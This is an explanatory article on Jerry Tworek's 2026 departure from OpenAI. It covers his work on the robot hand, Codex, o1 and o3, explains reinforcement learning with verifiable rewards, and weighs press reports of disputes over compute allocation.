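# Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI and his case for a different kind of AI research

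## Who is Jerry Tworek, and what did he announce?

Jerry Tworek is a Polish AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2019 until January 2026. He is best known for leading the team behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. When Tworek left, he was a vice president of research and ran the Reasoning Models team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

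Tworek announced his departure on 5 January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast episode he recorded a few days later. He told his colleagues in a memo and then posted the news on X, as Wang reported in *OpenAI loses key research leader Jerry Tworek after seven-year tenure*. He wrote that he was leaving after nearly seven years to try to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

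Most of the press coverage focused on that one phrase. The Decoder took it as a dig at chief executive Sam Altman's emphasis on products and revenue, but this was a guess, since Tworek had not yet explained himself in public. The rest of the message was warm. Tworek called OpenAI "a special company" in the longer passage quoted in Inshorts' *OpenAI's RL VP quits to do research that is 'hard to do'*. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years*, reported that he found the decision emotionally difficult and expected the company's influence to grow. He named no new employer.

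### From Warsaw to OpenAI

Tworek grew up in Poland and went to the University of Warsaw intending to become a mathematician. The Org's *Jerry Tworek* lists him there from 2008 to 2013, with a bachelor's and then a master's degree in applied mathematics. That seems to conflict with The MAD Podcast's October 2025 interview with him, *How GPT-5 Thinks*, which has a chapter titled "Dropping out of School". In *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, a written summary of the interview, Kowalski attributes his change of course to weariness with the rigidity of academic life, so he most likely gave up an academic career rather than his degree.

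While still a student, Tworek interned at Google, where he worked on measuring delays in computer systems and then on collaborative filtering, which recommends things to a person based on the choices of similar people. In 2012 he did a second internship, in JP Morgan's equity derivatives business. According to The Org, from 2013 he worked as a quantitative analyst at Decura, as a graphics engineer at Platige Image, and then as a senior quantitative researcher at Independent View, where he developed investment strategies. TrendForce's *OpenAI Loses Key Reasoning Leader Jerry Tworek* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says he spent five years in Amsterdam designing futures trading strategies, which fits the Independent View job. Kowalski adds that Tworek co-founded a hedge fund, but nothing in The Org's listing matches that, and on his own site, *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, he calls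 himself only a "former quant trader".

According to Kowalski, Tworek was drawn out of finance by DQN, a program from the DeepMind laboratory that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. He had not thought much of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, as examples of intelligence, but DQN seemed different to him because it learned complicated behaviour by trial and reward. He joined OpenAI in 2019. His title was research scientist in neural program synthesis, which means getting neural networks to write computer programs, but he first worked on the project that taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube.

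### What he led and what he contributed to

Press accounts of Tworek's departure credit him with a great deal. TrendForce repeated the titles "Father of Reasoning Models" and "Father of Programming/Code" from a Chinese report, which had taken them from a WeChat account. According to Panda, he managed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as vice president from 2022. The list of work on his personal homepage is more careful. A personal homepage is likely to err on the generous side, so its modest entries are more believable.

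| Date | Work | Tworek's part, as he describes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube | Delivered one of the core breakthroughs |
| June 2021 | Model behind GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant | Carried out all stages of the research and trained the model |
| August 2021 | Codex, models that write code | Primary contributor |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | His team's research made it useful to programmers |
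| March 2023 | GPT-4 | His team's research made it strong at programming |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins and code interpreter | Led the research |
| September 2024 | o1 | Led the team |
| April 2025 | o3, the successor to o1 | Scaled up the o1 research with his colleagues |
| May 2025 | Codex again, now an agent that works on whole code repositories | Trained and deployed it with his colleagues, on top of o3 |
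| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | The technology behind o3 also trained it |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The model draws heavily on o3 |

Tworek says he led the work on plugins and o1 and was a hands-on author of the early code models. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, he claims credit only for the programming ability. His smaller claims are that he supervised and advised a project on filling in missing text in the middle of a document, and that ideas from his code work could also be applied to mathematical word problems.

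Some of the credit belongs to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI and a fellow Pole. Zaremba led the team that taught the robot hand its first skill, turning a toy block in its fingers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Wojciech Zaremba*. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba*, the host introduces him as head of the language and code generation teams, whose projects include Copilot and Codex. Tworek therefore trained Copilot's model in a group that Zaremba ran.

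The date of his promotion to vice president of research is less certain. Panda gives 2022, but a version of his homepage that lists GPT-5, from August 2025, still describes him as "a research lead". Either the promotion came later or he had not updated that line. The MAD Podcast was calling him vice president of research by October 2025.

### OpenAI in 2019 and in 2026

Core Memory puts OpenAI's staff at about thirty when Tworek arrived. That is probably too low for the whole organisation, since OpenAI gave a figure of around 100 in spring 2019, though thirty may be a fair memory of the circle he worked in. Either way, OpenAI was small and had no product that the general public used. It still operated largely as a nonprofit research laboratory, though it set up a commercial arm, OpenAI LP, in 2019, according to Poland Weekly's *Wojciech Zaręba, co-founder of OpenAI* (2025).

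By January 2026 OpenAI employed thousands. According to Kowalski, its research department had about 600 people the previous autumn and concentrated its resources on three or four core projects, with a good deal of freedom for researchers inside each one. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users and the company planned to go public, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 had valued the company at $500 billion. The growth has continued since, and in September 2026 Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discussed whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage.

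In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee describes how the atmosphere at the company changed. Staff were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) while running a product that people consulted about their health, and they watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely. Tworek describes a similar change in *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a summary of his Core Memory interview. He recalls moving freely between research directions when the company was small and finding the work more specialised as it grew.

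### How the models work

A reader needs a few basic ideas about how language models work to see what kind of research he might have found hard to do at OpenAI.

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. A toy version with two weights could estimate the price of a flat from its floor area:

price = w × area + b

If w is 5,000 and b is 20,000, the predicted price of a 50-square-metre flat is 270,000. If the flat sold for 300,000, training raises both numbers slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to the next flat. A large language model has billions of weights, often hundreds of billions, and a person can rarely say what any single one is for. Training it works in much the same way. Each step compares the output with the target, works out which way to move each weight, and moves it a little.

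The transformer is a design for such a network. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and nearly all leading language models now use it. Its central operation is attention. As the model processes each word, it calculates how relevant the earlier words are and draws on them in proportion. In the sentence "the river rose until it covered the bank", a strong connection from "bank" back to "river" steers the model towards the riverside meaning of "bank" rather than the financial one.

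Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Given "The capital of Poland is", a model early in training might assign "Warsaw" a probability of 10%. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "Warsaw", the penalty is about 2.3 at 10% and would be about 0.1 at 90%. The training process adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains each next word. A model that predicts well across that much text has learned a lot of grammar and facts, and some ability to reason.

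Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples. Kowalski reports that Tworek likes to compare it to training a dog, which gets a treat for good behaviour and a show of displeasure for bad. For a language model, the reward is a number. Suppose the model tries 17 × 24 sixteen times and gets the correct answer, 408, five times. The training program scores those five attempts as 1 and the other eleven as 0, then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to write out the correct working, as long as the result can be checked.

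OpenAI built o1 by applying RL to a model that had already been pre-trained. The order matters because a network with no knowledge of language or arithmetic would almost never produce 408 by chance, so there would be nothing to reward. In *Learning Powerful Models*, Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer and later a researcher at OpenAI, describes the step to reasoning models as a move away from systems that need large amounts of data and towards models that learn more from less.

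Context is the text a model can read while it works on a task. If a user mentions that her sister is allergic to nuts and then asks for a cake recipe, the model takes account of the allergy because the sentence about it is still in the context. A new conversation doesn't include that sentence. Some products save notes about the user and insert them into later conversations, which puts the information back into the context without changing the model's weights.

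Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, and a user corrects it. Its answers may well be right for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is part of the context. But when another user asks about the same bridge the next day, the chatbot gives the wrong year again, because the exchange didn't change the weights. Companies regularly train new versions on newer material, but they do this separately, in advance and for all users at once. *Jerry Tworek* lists the lack of any learning after release among the main gaps that Tworek sees between current models and AGI.

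### What his departure left open

The announcement came at an odd time, less than three months after Tworek had explained on The MAD Podcast how pre-training and RL fit together. According to Kowalski's summary, he was confident then that OpenAI was on the right track, and thought new components would be added without discarding the old ones. Tworek later said he had once expected scaling up RL to lead directly to AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he now thought AGI would also require perception beyond text and continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing earlier knowledge.

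People first wanted to know whether this change of mind or a quarrel had driven him out. Zeff, in *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, cited sources who said the company had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction. People close to Tworek said the leadership had turned down his requests for computing power and staff, according to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Tworek came to argue that such refusals were typical of the whole industry and that no leading laboratory had room for the work he had in mind, though this one may have been only a single company's budget decision. His argument raises the questions of whether those laboratories are as alike as he says, whether a model with fixed weights lacks something that more training before release cannot supply, and whether anyone can build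 the alternative. He has since set out to build it at his own laboratory, Core Automation.

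## What did he build at OpenAI?

Most of Tworek's published work at OpenAI relies on one idea. A machine makes many attempts at a task, something checks the results, and the check determines which attempts to keep or learn from. He worked on it first with a robot hand, then with computer programs and school mathematics, and finally with o1 and o3, the reasoning models he became known for.

### The robot hand

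In the year he joined, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) reported that a five-fingered mechanical hand could solve the puzzle, though not reliably. Tworek was one of eighteen authors. The team trained the hand's controller with RL entirely in simulation, because practice on a physical hand is slow and expensive. But no simulation matches a real hand exactly, and a controller trained in only one simulated world tends to fail outside it. The team's software therefore kept varying properties of the simulated world, such as friction, and widened the variations as the controller improved. This prepared the controller for the differences between the simulation and the real hand.

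An ordinary program called the Kociemba solver worked out the moves for solving the cube, and the network only had to control the fingers that carried them out. The network also had a short-term memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that after training it still learned during a trial, while its weights stayed fixed. Tworek now argues that models must go on learning after release. This small network already did something similar, though only in temporary memory.

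### Programs and word problems

Computer programs are easier to practise on than a robot hand, because a computer can run a program and show at once whether it works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex this way. Codex was a version of GPT-3 with up to 12 billion weights that they had trained further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. Tworek is one of the paper's six joint first authors.

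Earlier tests often scored a model's program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This is a poor guide because correct programs can look quite different, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than right ones. They wrote a new test, HumanEval, with 164 small programming problems and an average of 7.7 automatic checks for each. They wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained published solutions to many well-known problems. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12 (5 + 7), since Python counts positions from zero. Codex solved this problem in 17% of its attempts.

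The paper's measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the checks. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all failures. With five attempts, two of them correct, and k = 2, it is 3/10, so pass@2 is 0.7. The score for the whole test is the average over all the problems.

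GPT-3 solved none of the problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct, self-contained functions, solved 37.7% and 77.5%. So the models could often write a working program within 100 attempts, but their own probabilities were a poor guide to which attempt it was. When the researchers picked the attempt that Codex-S gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, which closed only a small part of the gap between 37.7% and 77.5%.

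Three months later, Tworek was again an author on *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which tried to close a similar gap in mathematics by training a second model to pick among the answers. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. Language models of the time did badly on such problems because one early mistake spoiled every step after it.

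The researchers trained a model, the generator, on worked solutions. They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on those marks to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. Cobbe and colleagues found that this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

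When a 6-billion-weight model had to give its answer without writing out any steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. More attempts helped only up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, the search increasingly turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Because solutions were graded only on their final answers, some with faulty reasoning counted as correct.

The paper also estimated that, without verifiers or more data, a model would need 10^16 weights to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. This was a fair extrapolation of one method, but researchers got past it by changing the method. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion weights, paired with a verifier, after training on a large set of problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5.

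Both 2021 papers used the check only to choose among finished answers, not to train the model that wrote them. Reasoning models came from adding that training step.

### Q*, Strawberry and o1

Tworek worked on the project that became o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The project was first called Q*, then Strawberry, and Core Memory confirms that he was on it from the Q* stage. He says most people at the time were betting on larger pre-training runs, while a handful of "dreamers" thought that RL on top of a language model could produce abilities that pre-training alone never would (*Jerry Tworek*, the summary of his Core Memory interview).

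Noam Brown, another of the o1 researchers, remembers much debate about what should come after pre-training. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says that interest in reasoning and RL was at first more about learning from less data than about letting models think for longer. Ilge Akkaya, the first-listed author of the robot hand paper, also worked on Strawberry, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

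When early experiments worked, Tworek was excited but also felt some unease, which he thinks responsible researchers should feel. Rumours about Q* spread in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive for a few days. According to the interview summary, Tworek confirmed that worries about a jump in capability were connected with the crisis but said they did not fully explain it.

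### How a reasoning model is trained

OpenAI has never published the full training method for o1, but the outline is clear from its own description and from what DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published about a similar model a few months later. Training starts with a pre-trained model and a large collection of problems whose answers a program can check. It then repeats the cycle from the earlier example of 17 × 24. The model makes several attempts at a problem, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A checking program scores each attempt, by comparing the answer with the known result for a mathematics problem or by running the model's code on tests for a programming problem. The training program then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well.

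Researchers now call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025) traces the name to a paper on an open model called Tulu 3. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases the reward on people's judgements of the output. OpenAI had used it on GPT-4, whose long answers tended to lose coherence when the model first came out of pre-training, according to Kowalski.

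In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ]

Here x is a problem from the collection, y is one complete attempt at it, including the reasoning, and R(x, y) is the reward for that attempt. E is the expected value, the average over all the problems and all the attempts the model might make. The weights θ determine the probability π(y | x; θ) that the model writes attempt y when given problem x. If the reward is always 1 or 0, J(θ) is the expected share of problems the model gets right on one try.

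The program cannot compute that average exactly, so it estimates from a sample which way to move the weights. In the simplest version, each attempt contributes

change in θ = α × (R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x; θ)

The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of that attempt. α sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline, often the average reward for all attempts at the same problem. In the 17 × 24 example, five of sixteen attempts were right, so b is about 0.31 and the middle factor is 0.69 for each right attempt and −0.31 for each wrong one. The update therefore makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen fail, the middle factor is zero for every attempt and the weights don't change. If fifteen of the sixteen are right, the factor for a correct attempt is only 0.06, since there is little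 left to learn from it.

Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A comment on *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* gives the usual form for training on human feedback as R − λD, where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty like this, a model can start producing odd outputs that score well for the wrong reasons.

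The reward is a crude signal because it scores the whole attempt without identifying which steps were good. A lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a proper solution. Over many problems, though, training strengthens habits that lead to right answers more often than chance. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. *o1 a technical primer* describes the result as a search through possible solutions inside the chain of thought, with no separate search program.

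The best evidence that RL itself improves reasoning comes from DeepSeek, which applied it to a pre-trained model to produce R1-Zero. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the study notes *Reasoning Models*.

### What o1 could do

OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME when it released the model. In one, accuracy rises with the computing used for RL training. In the other, it rises with the computing that the same trained model uses to think about each problem. Both graphs show computing on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. The gains were therefore steady, but each took far more computing than the last. If ten times the computing added 15 points, for example, adding 30 would take a hundred times.

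The second graph was more novel. Until then, developers who wanted much better answers mostly had to train a better model. Now they could also let the same model reason for longer, and spend the extra money only on the questions that needed it. Longer reasoning doesn't help with every question. Brown's example in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* is a person's date of birth, because a model without web access can't work out a date it hasn't learned.

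The figures below come from OpenAI. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without this training, and o1-preview was the early version of o1 that OpenAI released first.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
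| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

The main text of the same post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, without explaining the difference, but o1 scored far higher either way. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. By that measure, o1 would finish ahead of GPT-4o about 145 times for every time it finished behind. The idea behind the 2021 verifiers was still useful. When OpenAI had o1 attempt each AIME problem 1,000 times and ranked the attempts with a learned scoring function, the score rose to 93%.

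The improvement was uneven. In blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. In an outside test on the ARC-AGI puzzles, ARC Prize found only modest scores and asked in *OpenAI o1 Results* why they lagged so far behind the exam results.

### o3 and the hand-made strategies

OpenAI also entered o1-ioi, a version of o1, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school pupils. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper that lists Tworek among its four leaders, compares o1-ioi with o3 to examine whether people should design a model's contest strategy or let the model learn one.

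The o1-ioi system combined extra RL on programming problems with an elaborate strategy designed by people. Each IOI problem has several subtasks that earn points separately. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 programs and had the model write random test inputs. It ran the programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks. The team had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.

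The o1-ioi system scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile, under the same rules as the pupils: ten hours for six problems, with 50 submissions per problem. Fifty submissions picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so its selection strategy added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the system scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. As with Codex, the system could generate good answers, but picking them out was difficult.

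The researchers later gave o3 the same six problems. They generated about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, instead of 10,000 for each subtask. For the 50 submissions, they chose the programs on which o3 had spent the most computing. o3 scored 395.64, enough for gold within the normal submission limit. On Codeforces, o1-ioi had reached a rating of 1,807 with the extra training alone and 2,214 with the hand-made strategy added. An early version of o3 reached 2,724, higher than 99.8% of competitors.

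During training, o3 learned a way to check its work that nobody had designed for it. For some problems, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both programs on small cases and compared the outputs. This did part of the job that o1-ioi's test inputs and groups had done.

This supports the paper's conclusion that large-scale RL can replace strategies designed by people, but the comparison isn't clean. The o3 model was trained with far more computing than o1, and it attempted the IOI problems after the contest rather than during it. Its Codeforces result also relied on a separate learned scoring function to choose ten submissions from more than a thousand attempts. The paper doesn't report results for o3 with o1-ioi's strategy added, which would have shown whether such strategies still helped. It does show that a stronger model with a very simple selection rule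 beat a weaker one with a complicated strategy.

The paper noted that the best human programmers were still well ahead of o3, but that soon changed. In October 2025 Tworek explained on The MAD Podcast how OpenAI had won the world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, without training specifically for it.

### Why pre-training came first, and tools last

RL had beaten the best human players at Go and the video game Dota years before o1, but it took until 2024 to produce a reasoning model. Tworek attributes the delay to the game-playing systems' lack of knowledge about the world. They learned from scratch inside a game, which in his view gave them only the reactions of a "lizard brain", as the interview summary puts it. The summary's description of them as having "failed" is too harsh if it refers to the games themselves. He must mean that their skill didn't transfer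 beyond the game. Pre-training gives a model general concepts, which RL can then teach it to use.

Zaremba came to a similar view after the robot hand. The robotics team had expected to get very far with RL and data it generated itself, but he later decided that pre-training was a much more efficient way to get most of the intelligence. Tworek told The MAD Podcast in 2025 that pre-training and RL need each other, and he rejected the idea that RL alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, according to Kowalski.

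He admits that o1 was of little use at first. In *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of another interview, he calls it "kind of cool with puzzles" and says it had no real market when OpenAI decided to commit to reasoning models, a decision he counts among the company's most important. A model that can only reason is limited to what it learned in training and what the user has typed in. The first version the public tried, o1-preview, had not been trained to run code or edit files.

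OpenAI had already trained the full o1 to run code, but o3 could use several tools and sources as it reasoned and would keep digging for an answer. Kowalski reports that it was the first reasoning model Tworek fully trusted. It was also much better than o1 at ordinary software work. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that an early o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in existing software.

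The method is now standard across the industry. By December 2025, Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* was referring to "today's RLVR era". In 2026, OpenAI was extending RL from puzzles and contests to everyday professional work, as described in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*.

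## Why did he leave?

With reasoning models established, Tworek wanted to work on network designs that might replace the transformer and on continual learning, The Decoder reported. In his exit interview, he said high-risk work had become hard to do as OpenAI grew more conservative, according to Core Memory. He later said he had gone to work on models that can learn from failure, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*.

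Tworek didn't describe a quarrel. When the interviewers asked about specific problems at OpenAI, he stayed vague, though he suggested that departures are sometimes a symptom of deeper trouble. The public information about a dispute comes from two press reports. Zeff wrote the first, for Wired. Cristina Criddle wrote the second, fuller report, which the Financial Times published on 3 February 2026. The Irish Times also ran it, as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

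| Claim | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- |
| The research he wanted to do was hard to do at OpenAI | Tworek |
| OpenAI sided with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in a dispute over research direction | Wired's unnamed sources |
| The leadership refused Tworek's requests for computing power and staff, which ended in a stand-off with Pachocki | Unnamed people close to Tworek, in the Financial Times |
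| Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing language model architecture more promising | Unnamed people familiar with the dispute, in the Financial Times |
| OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT | Ten current and former employees, unnamed, in the Financial Times |
| Long-term research still receives most of OpenAI's computing power and investment | Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, in the Financial Times |

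The ten employees vouch for the general shift of resources, but the newspaper doesn't say how many of them knew anything about Tworek's case. Some of its sources may also have spoken to Wired, so the second report may not be fully independent confirmation of the first.

Still, the dispute over direction that Wired reported and the refused requests that the Financial Times reported are probably the same event. Pachocki helps to set OpenAI's research direction and to decide which projects get computing power. If he thought Tworek's approach was wrong, refusing him resources would follow naturally.

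### How OpenAI divides its computing power

AI researchers run their experiments on GPUs, the specialised chips used to train models. Even a very rich company has a limited number of them, so each large experiment delays another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had been short of computing power for years. He said every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much computing power they get, and that dividing it among teams causes the most intense conversations inside the company.

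Researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a Core Memory podcast interview released five weeks before Tworek resigned, Chen described how the executives choose. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen put the research staff at about 500, or fewer than two people per project on average. A few core projects take far more people than that, so many of the others must be very small.

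Chen said the hardest decision is telling people that OpenAI can't fund their project for now. Work outside the main priorities can continue, but it has to be "clearly number two". He added that researchers are very creative about making backroom deals for GPUs.

A small allocation of chips can be as bad as none. Several people told the Financial Times that researchers who don't work on language models often had requests denied in recent months, or got too little to validate their ideas. Suppose a researcher believes that a new network design will overtake the transformer once both have ten billion weights. If she gets only enough chips to train a hundred million weights, the transformer may still win, and she won't know whether her idea is wrong or her model is too small. Her project will then probably rank lower in the next review. If it needs a year to produce a convincing result, it has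 to get through six to twelve such reviews.

In a spring 2026 interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Pachocki explained his rule for allocating computing power. According to the transcript Chiang published in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, OpenAI reserves a large block of computing power for the methods it expects to improve most as they grow, even when the chips would be more useful elsewhere at the time, because many smaller, worthwhile projects would otherwise use them up. He sets priorities by asking whether the team understands a method, whether it will work at a larger scale, and whether later research can build on it. A new approach to continual learning starts at a disadvantage under these criteria, because nobody can show that it works at scale without first getting the computing power to try it.

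OpenAI seems to have tightened its control over computing power after Tworek left. In June 2026 Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* that the company was trying to direct it more firmly from the top. Each part of the research organisation puts roughly three to five bets into the main plan, and these get large blocks of computing power. Managers also get flexible pools to use on ideas they believe in. A manager could therefore still support an unusual project, though a flexible pool might be too small for a very large experiment.

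OpenAI had disputes over computing power before the rivalry of 2025. It had publicly promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got that share. The team received far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. OpenAI had made no such public promise to Tworek.

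### The code red

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier because of ChatGPT, and that Google's new model, Gemini 3, was now the threat. Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was quickly getting better at writing code.

Altman called for a "surge" of work to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other efforts, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Gizmodo reported that the delayed projects included health and shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, and that some staff would move between teams temporarily.

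Everything on that list is a product or a source of revenue. None of these reports mentions a cut to long-term research, although the transfers may have taken people away from it. The memo also came too late to explain Tworek's departure well. It preceded his announcement by only five weeks, whereas the Financial Times's sources describe months of refusals.

OpenAI had begun to concentrate on its existing approach well before the memo. In the Core Memory interview, recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out, Chen said the company had spent the previous six months strengthening its pre-training, part of the established way of building language models. At about the same time, according to Tworek's friends, he was asking for resources to try a different way.

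In the interview, which awkwardly came out on the same day as Altman's memo, Chen warned against getting caught up in the competition. He argued that an incremental update might put a company ahead for a few weeks or months, but finding the next paradigm would matter much more. The two positions can coexist, since Chen was talking about research and Altman was giving orders about products. But research and products compete for the same people and chips, and the former employees who spoke to the Financial Times thought the race was taking priority. One called it "cut-throat" and said that such heavy spending pushes companies towards what they already know how to do.

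The narrowing also affected teams outside Tworek's field. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because the company saw their work as less relevant to ChatGPT. Later events support this account in Sora's case. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, and the head of the project left a few weeks later, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

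### Two departures with other causes

The Financial Times linked two more departures to the same change of strategy. Andrea Vallone had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, according to TechBriefly, and joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. Vallone didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

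Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, before the code red. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company.

Vallone's complaint was about the effects of a very popular product, and Cunningham's was about independence. Neither concerned computing power or model design. Together with Tworek's case, they suggest that ChatGPT's success was straining several kinds of research at once, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI had stopped funding new approaches to AI.

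### OpenAI's reply

Chen rejected the Financial Times's description of the company. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still took the majority of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves. He argued that releasing products improved the science by giving researchers faster feedback. He had earlier told Core Memory that exploratory research used more computing power than training the models OpenAI releases.

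He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, and it doesn't contradict the employees as directly as it seems to. For example, a laboratory could spend 60% of its computing power on exploration, with nearly all of that going to new ways to train transformers. Its research chief would be right that most of the computing power goes to long-term research, and a researcher who wants to replace the transformer would still be right that there is almost none for him. The work that led to o1 would have counted as exploration even though it was built on an ordinary language model.

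Chen's published reply also leaves out what Tworek asked for and why the company refused. A company would rarely discuss that in public about a senior employee who has just left.

### What Tworek and Pachocki disagreed about

Pachocki had backed risky research before. Reasoning models, the work that made Tworek's name, were once an unpopular bet, and Chen told Latent Space that the work got going largely because of the conviction of Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever (an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time) and others. If the reports are right, Pachocki considered Tworek's next risky idea and wasn't persuaded.

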